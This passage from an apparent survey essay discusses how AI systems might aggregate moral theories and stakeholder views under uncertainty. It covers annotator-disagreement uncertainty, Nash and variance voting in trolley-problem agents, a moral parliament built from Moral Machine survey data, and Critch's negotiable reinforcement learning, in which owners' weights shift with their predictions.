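The figures for faces come from *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026). The aleatoric measure tracks disagreement better, but the epistemic one does so almost as well, so the separation is only partial. The figures for text come from *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), and the drop on test data suggests the measure is less reliable on new cases. Training the model on labels of annotators' disagreement helps considerably. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), it raised the aleatoric measure's correlation from 0.523 to 0.785.

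Even a perfect separation of this kind would not settle how the system should treat the 70/30 split. Noise in one person's answers and disagreement among 100 people both count as aleatoric, because collecting more answers of the same kind would leave the split at 70/30. But the system should ignore the minority answers if they are noise, and if they reflect disagreement, it may owe something to the people who gave them.

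### Crowds treated as credences

Researchers who build moral uncertainty into machines have sometimes blurred the distinction between disagreement among people and one agent's uncertainty about values. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with credences divided between utilitarianism and a deontological theory. They suggest the credences could come from the system designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders, and they picture a theory's credence as its share of an imagined electorate.

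"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" compares two rules for theories without a common scale. In *Nash voting*, each theory is a separate learner with a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent weights each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution. *Variance voting* applies variance normalisation, averaging the variance over the situations the agent can encounter.

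In one environment, a trolley is heading for X people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it towards two people, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, although diverting it is nearly the best option on both theories when X is large. Each theory cast its votes for its own favourite option, so the favourite of the theory with the higher credence won. In a simpler environment with two options, Nash voting's choice also didn't depend on the number of people on the track, unless the agent expected to face a second dilemma with the same budget. Variance voting compromised when the credences were close, and its choices depended on the number of people.

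Variance voting had a different flaw, which Ecoffet and Lehman showed by adding a "doomsday" action to a choice between diverting the trolley towards one person and letting it hit X people. Doomsday was worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The agent never chose it, but adding it often changed the choice from diverting to doing nothing. Suppose X is 5 and the agent normalises over this one choice. Without doomsday, it diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.5. Doomsday greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian values, which raises the threshold to about 0.89.

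These results about the rules don't depend on where the credences came from, but the source affects what the agent should do next. A designer with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism should lower it if she finds a convincing objection to the theory. If instead 60% of stakeholders are utilitarians, her discovery doesn't change how many of them there are, and she would need a reason to overrule them. Ecoffet and Lehman note elsewhere that credences suggest only one of the theories may turn out to be correct, whereas the division of votes in an electorate doesn't suggest this.

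In *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, Kuilman, Andriamahery, Jonker and colleagues (2023) applied the Borda rule to data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failing brakes should hit. They selected the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas and calculated how often each respondent's choices fitted each of six principles, such as saving the most human lives or protecting pedestrians who are crossing legally. They treated these frequencies as credences, averaged them across respondents, and gave each principle seats in a parliament of 100 in proportion to its average credence.

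The parliament then voted on the dilemmas by majority, by My Favourite Theory or by Borda, in which a delegate could give each option 1, 0 or −1. Kuilman and colleagues counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated. Borda seemed to do well on average, but they decided it would be misleading to call it better, because the standard deviation was about 1 principle under every rule and the results depended on how they had formulated the principles.

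Their credences are also hard to interpret. In a dilemma without animals, the choice that saves the most human lives also saves the most sentient beings, so someone who is certain of one principle scores highly on both. Averaging then hides whether people disagree with one another or are each uncertain. Two principles get 50 seats each if half of a population is certain of one and half is certain of the other, but also if everyone splits their credence evenly between them. People who are uncertain might all welcome a cautious compromise or more moral research, whereas in the polarised population nobody thinks they need either, and any decision overrules someone.

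In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), stakeholders rank moral theories by how much they believe them, and a higher-ranked theory takes strict priority over a lower-ranked one. Stakeholders don't have to assign numerical credences. But if they find one theory only slightly more plausible than another, the more plausible one still prevails, however much is at stake according to the other.

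Disagreement and uncertainty are nevertheless connected. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that uncertainty about norms is the rational response to disagreement between people and between theories. So a survey can be evidence about which hypothesis is correct, but its percentages need not be the right credences. If 70 respondents all got their view from the same teacher, their agreement may be little more evidence than one person's opinion, even though they still have 70 votes. The paper also raises the concern that an AI system's norms might give some people illegitimate authority over others, and this concern remains however carefully a designer sets her credences.

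### Owners whose predictions come true

Sometimes people's weights should apparently change exactly as credences do. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two people, companies or states that share a machine but have different beliefs and aims. He wanted to make sharing attractive enough that states, for example, would build one system together instead of racing to build rival ones.

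In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot splits the cake evenly, each gets a value of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy to an even split.

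A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow it. If Alice's share of the weight is r, giving her the whole cake is worth 30r, giving it all to Bob is worth 30(1 − r), and splitting it is worth 20. So the robot splits the cake when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives all of it to the same person, whatever its colour.

Critch's theorem describes the policies that are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy is better for one owner, by that owner's own beliefs, without being worse for the other. Each of them maximises a weighted sum of what the owners expect before the robot observes anything. Because the robot can choose a different action for each observation o, it can maximise the part of the sum that belongs to each observation separately. After observing o, it therefore chooses the action with the highest value of

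w₁P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ given o and the action) + w₂P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ given o and the action),

where P₁ and E₁ use Alice's beliefs, and P₂ and E₂ use Bob's. Their original weights, w₁ and w₂, are multiplied by the probabilities they gave to what the robot saw. If the weights start at 1:1 and the cake looks red, they become 0.9:0.1, or 9:1. Alice's share is then above 2/3, so she gets the cake. A second observation of this kind would make the weights 81:1. If the owners had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the result would be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

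An agent with equal credence in two hypotheses, one giving a red cake a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, would also end up at 9:1 after seeing a red cake. Critch uses this fact in his proof, where he imagines a coin toss that determines both whose beliefs are true and whose utility function is correct. He shows that the best policy for an agent uncertain about the toss is Pareto optimal for the two owners. But he says the resemblance to Bayesian updating is algebraic and the meaning is quite different. For the agent, red is evidence for a hypothesis about value, while for the robot it shows only that Alice was better at predicting the cake's colour.

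Critch interprets the policy as settling a bet, and the bet has the flaw Mongin found in spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob get 40 in total if they split the cake and 30 if one of them takes it all, whatever the cake's colour. The theorem also doesn't determine what the original weights should be, since a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto optimal.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent that works this way. It moves across a grid on behalf of two owners. One wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that moves fail 20% of the time. On a grid where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 at frame 9. Each successful move had multiplied the second owner's relative weight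 by 0.8, leaving about 17% of it after eight moves.

On the slippery grid, the agent's first move failed. The first owner had given this a probability of zero, so her weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. The agent would be right to discard a hypothesis that ruled out slipping, but an owner who was wrong about the ice still wants the agent to reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues recognise that such an owner may be tempted to end the cooperation, so they simulated what the losing owner would expect at each step. The second owner's expectations fell sharply only once the agent turned, while the first owner's collapsed at once. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) acknowledge that owners usually still exist after they have built a system, and leave modelling their continued control to future work.

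Whether the losing owner has a claim depends partly on how the policy came about. Critch assumes that both owners know the policy and each other's beliefs. If Bob agreed on those terms, he has little to complain about when the cake looks red. He has a stronger complaint if a government adopted the policy for him, or if Alice had seen the cake beforehand and kept quiet. He may also have needs that no bet should put at risk.

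One remedy is to guarantee each owner a minimum share of the weight. If Bob's share can't fall below 0.35, Alice's can't rise above 0.65, so the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. Each owner expects, by their own beliefs, to get 7 less than they would from the bet, but neither can end up with nothing. Giving a hypothesis the same guarantee would force an agent to keep 35% of the weight on it even after the evidence had refuted it.
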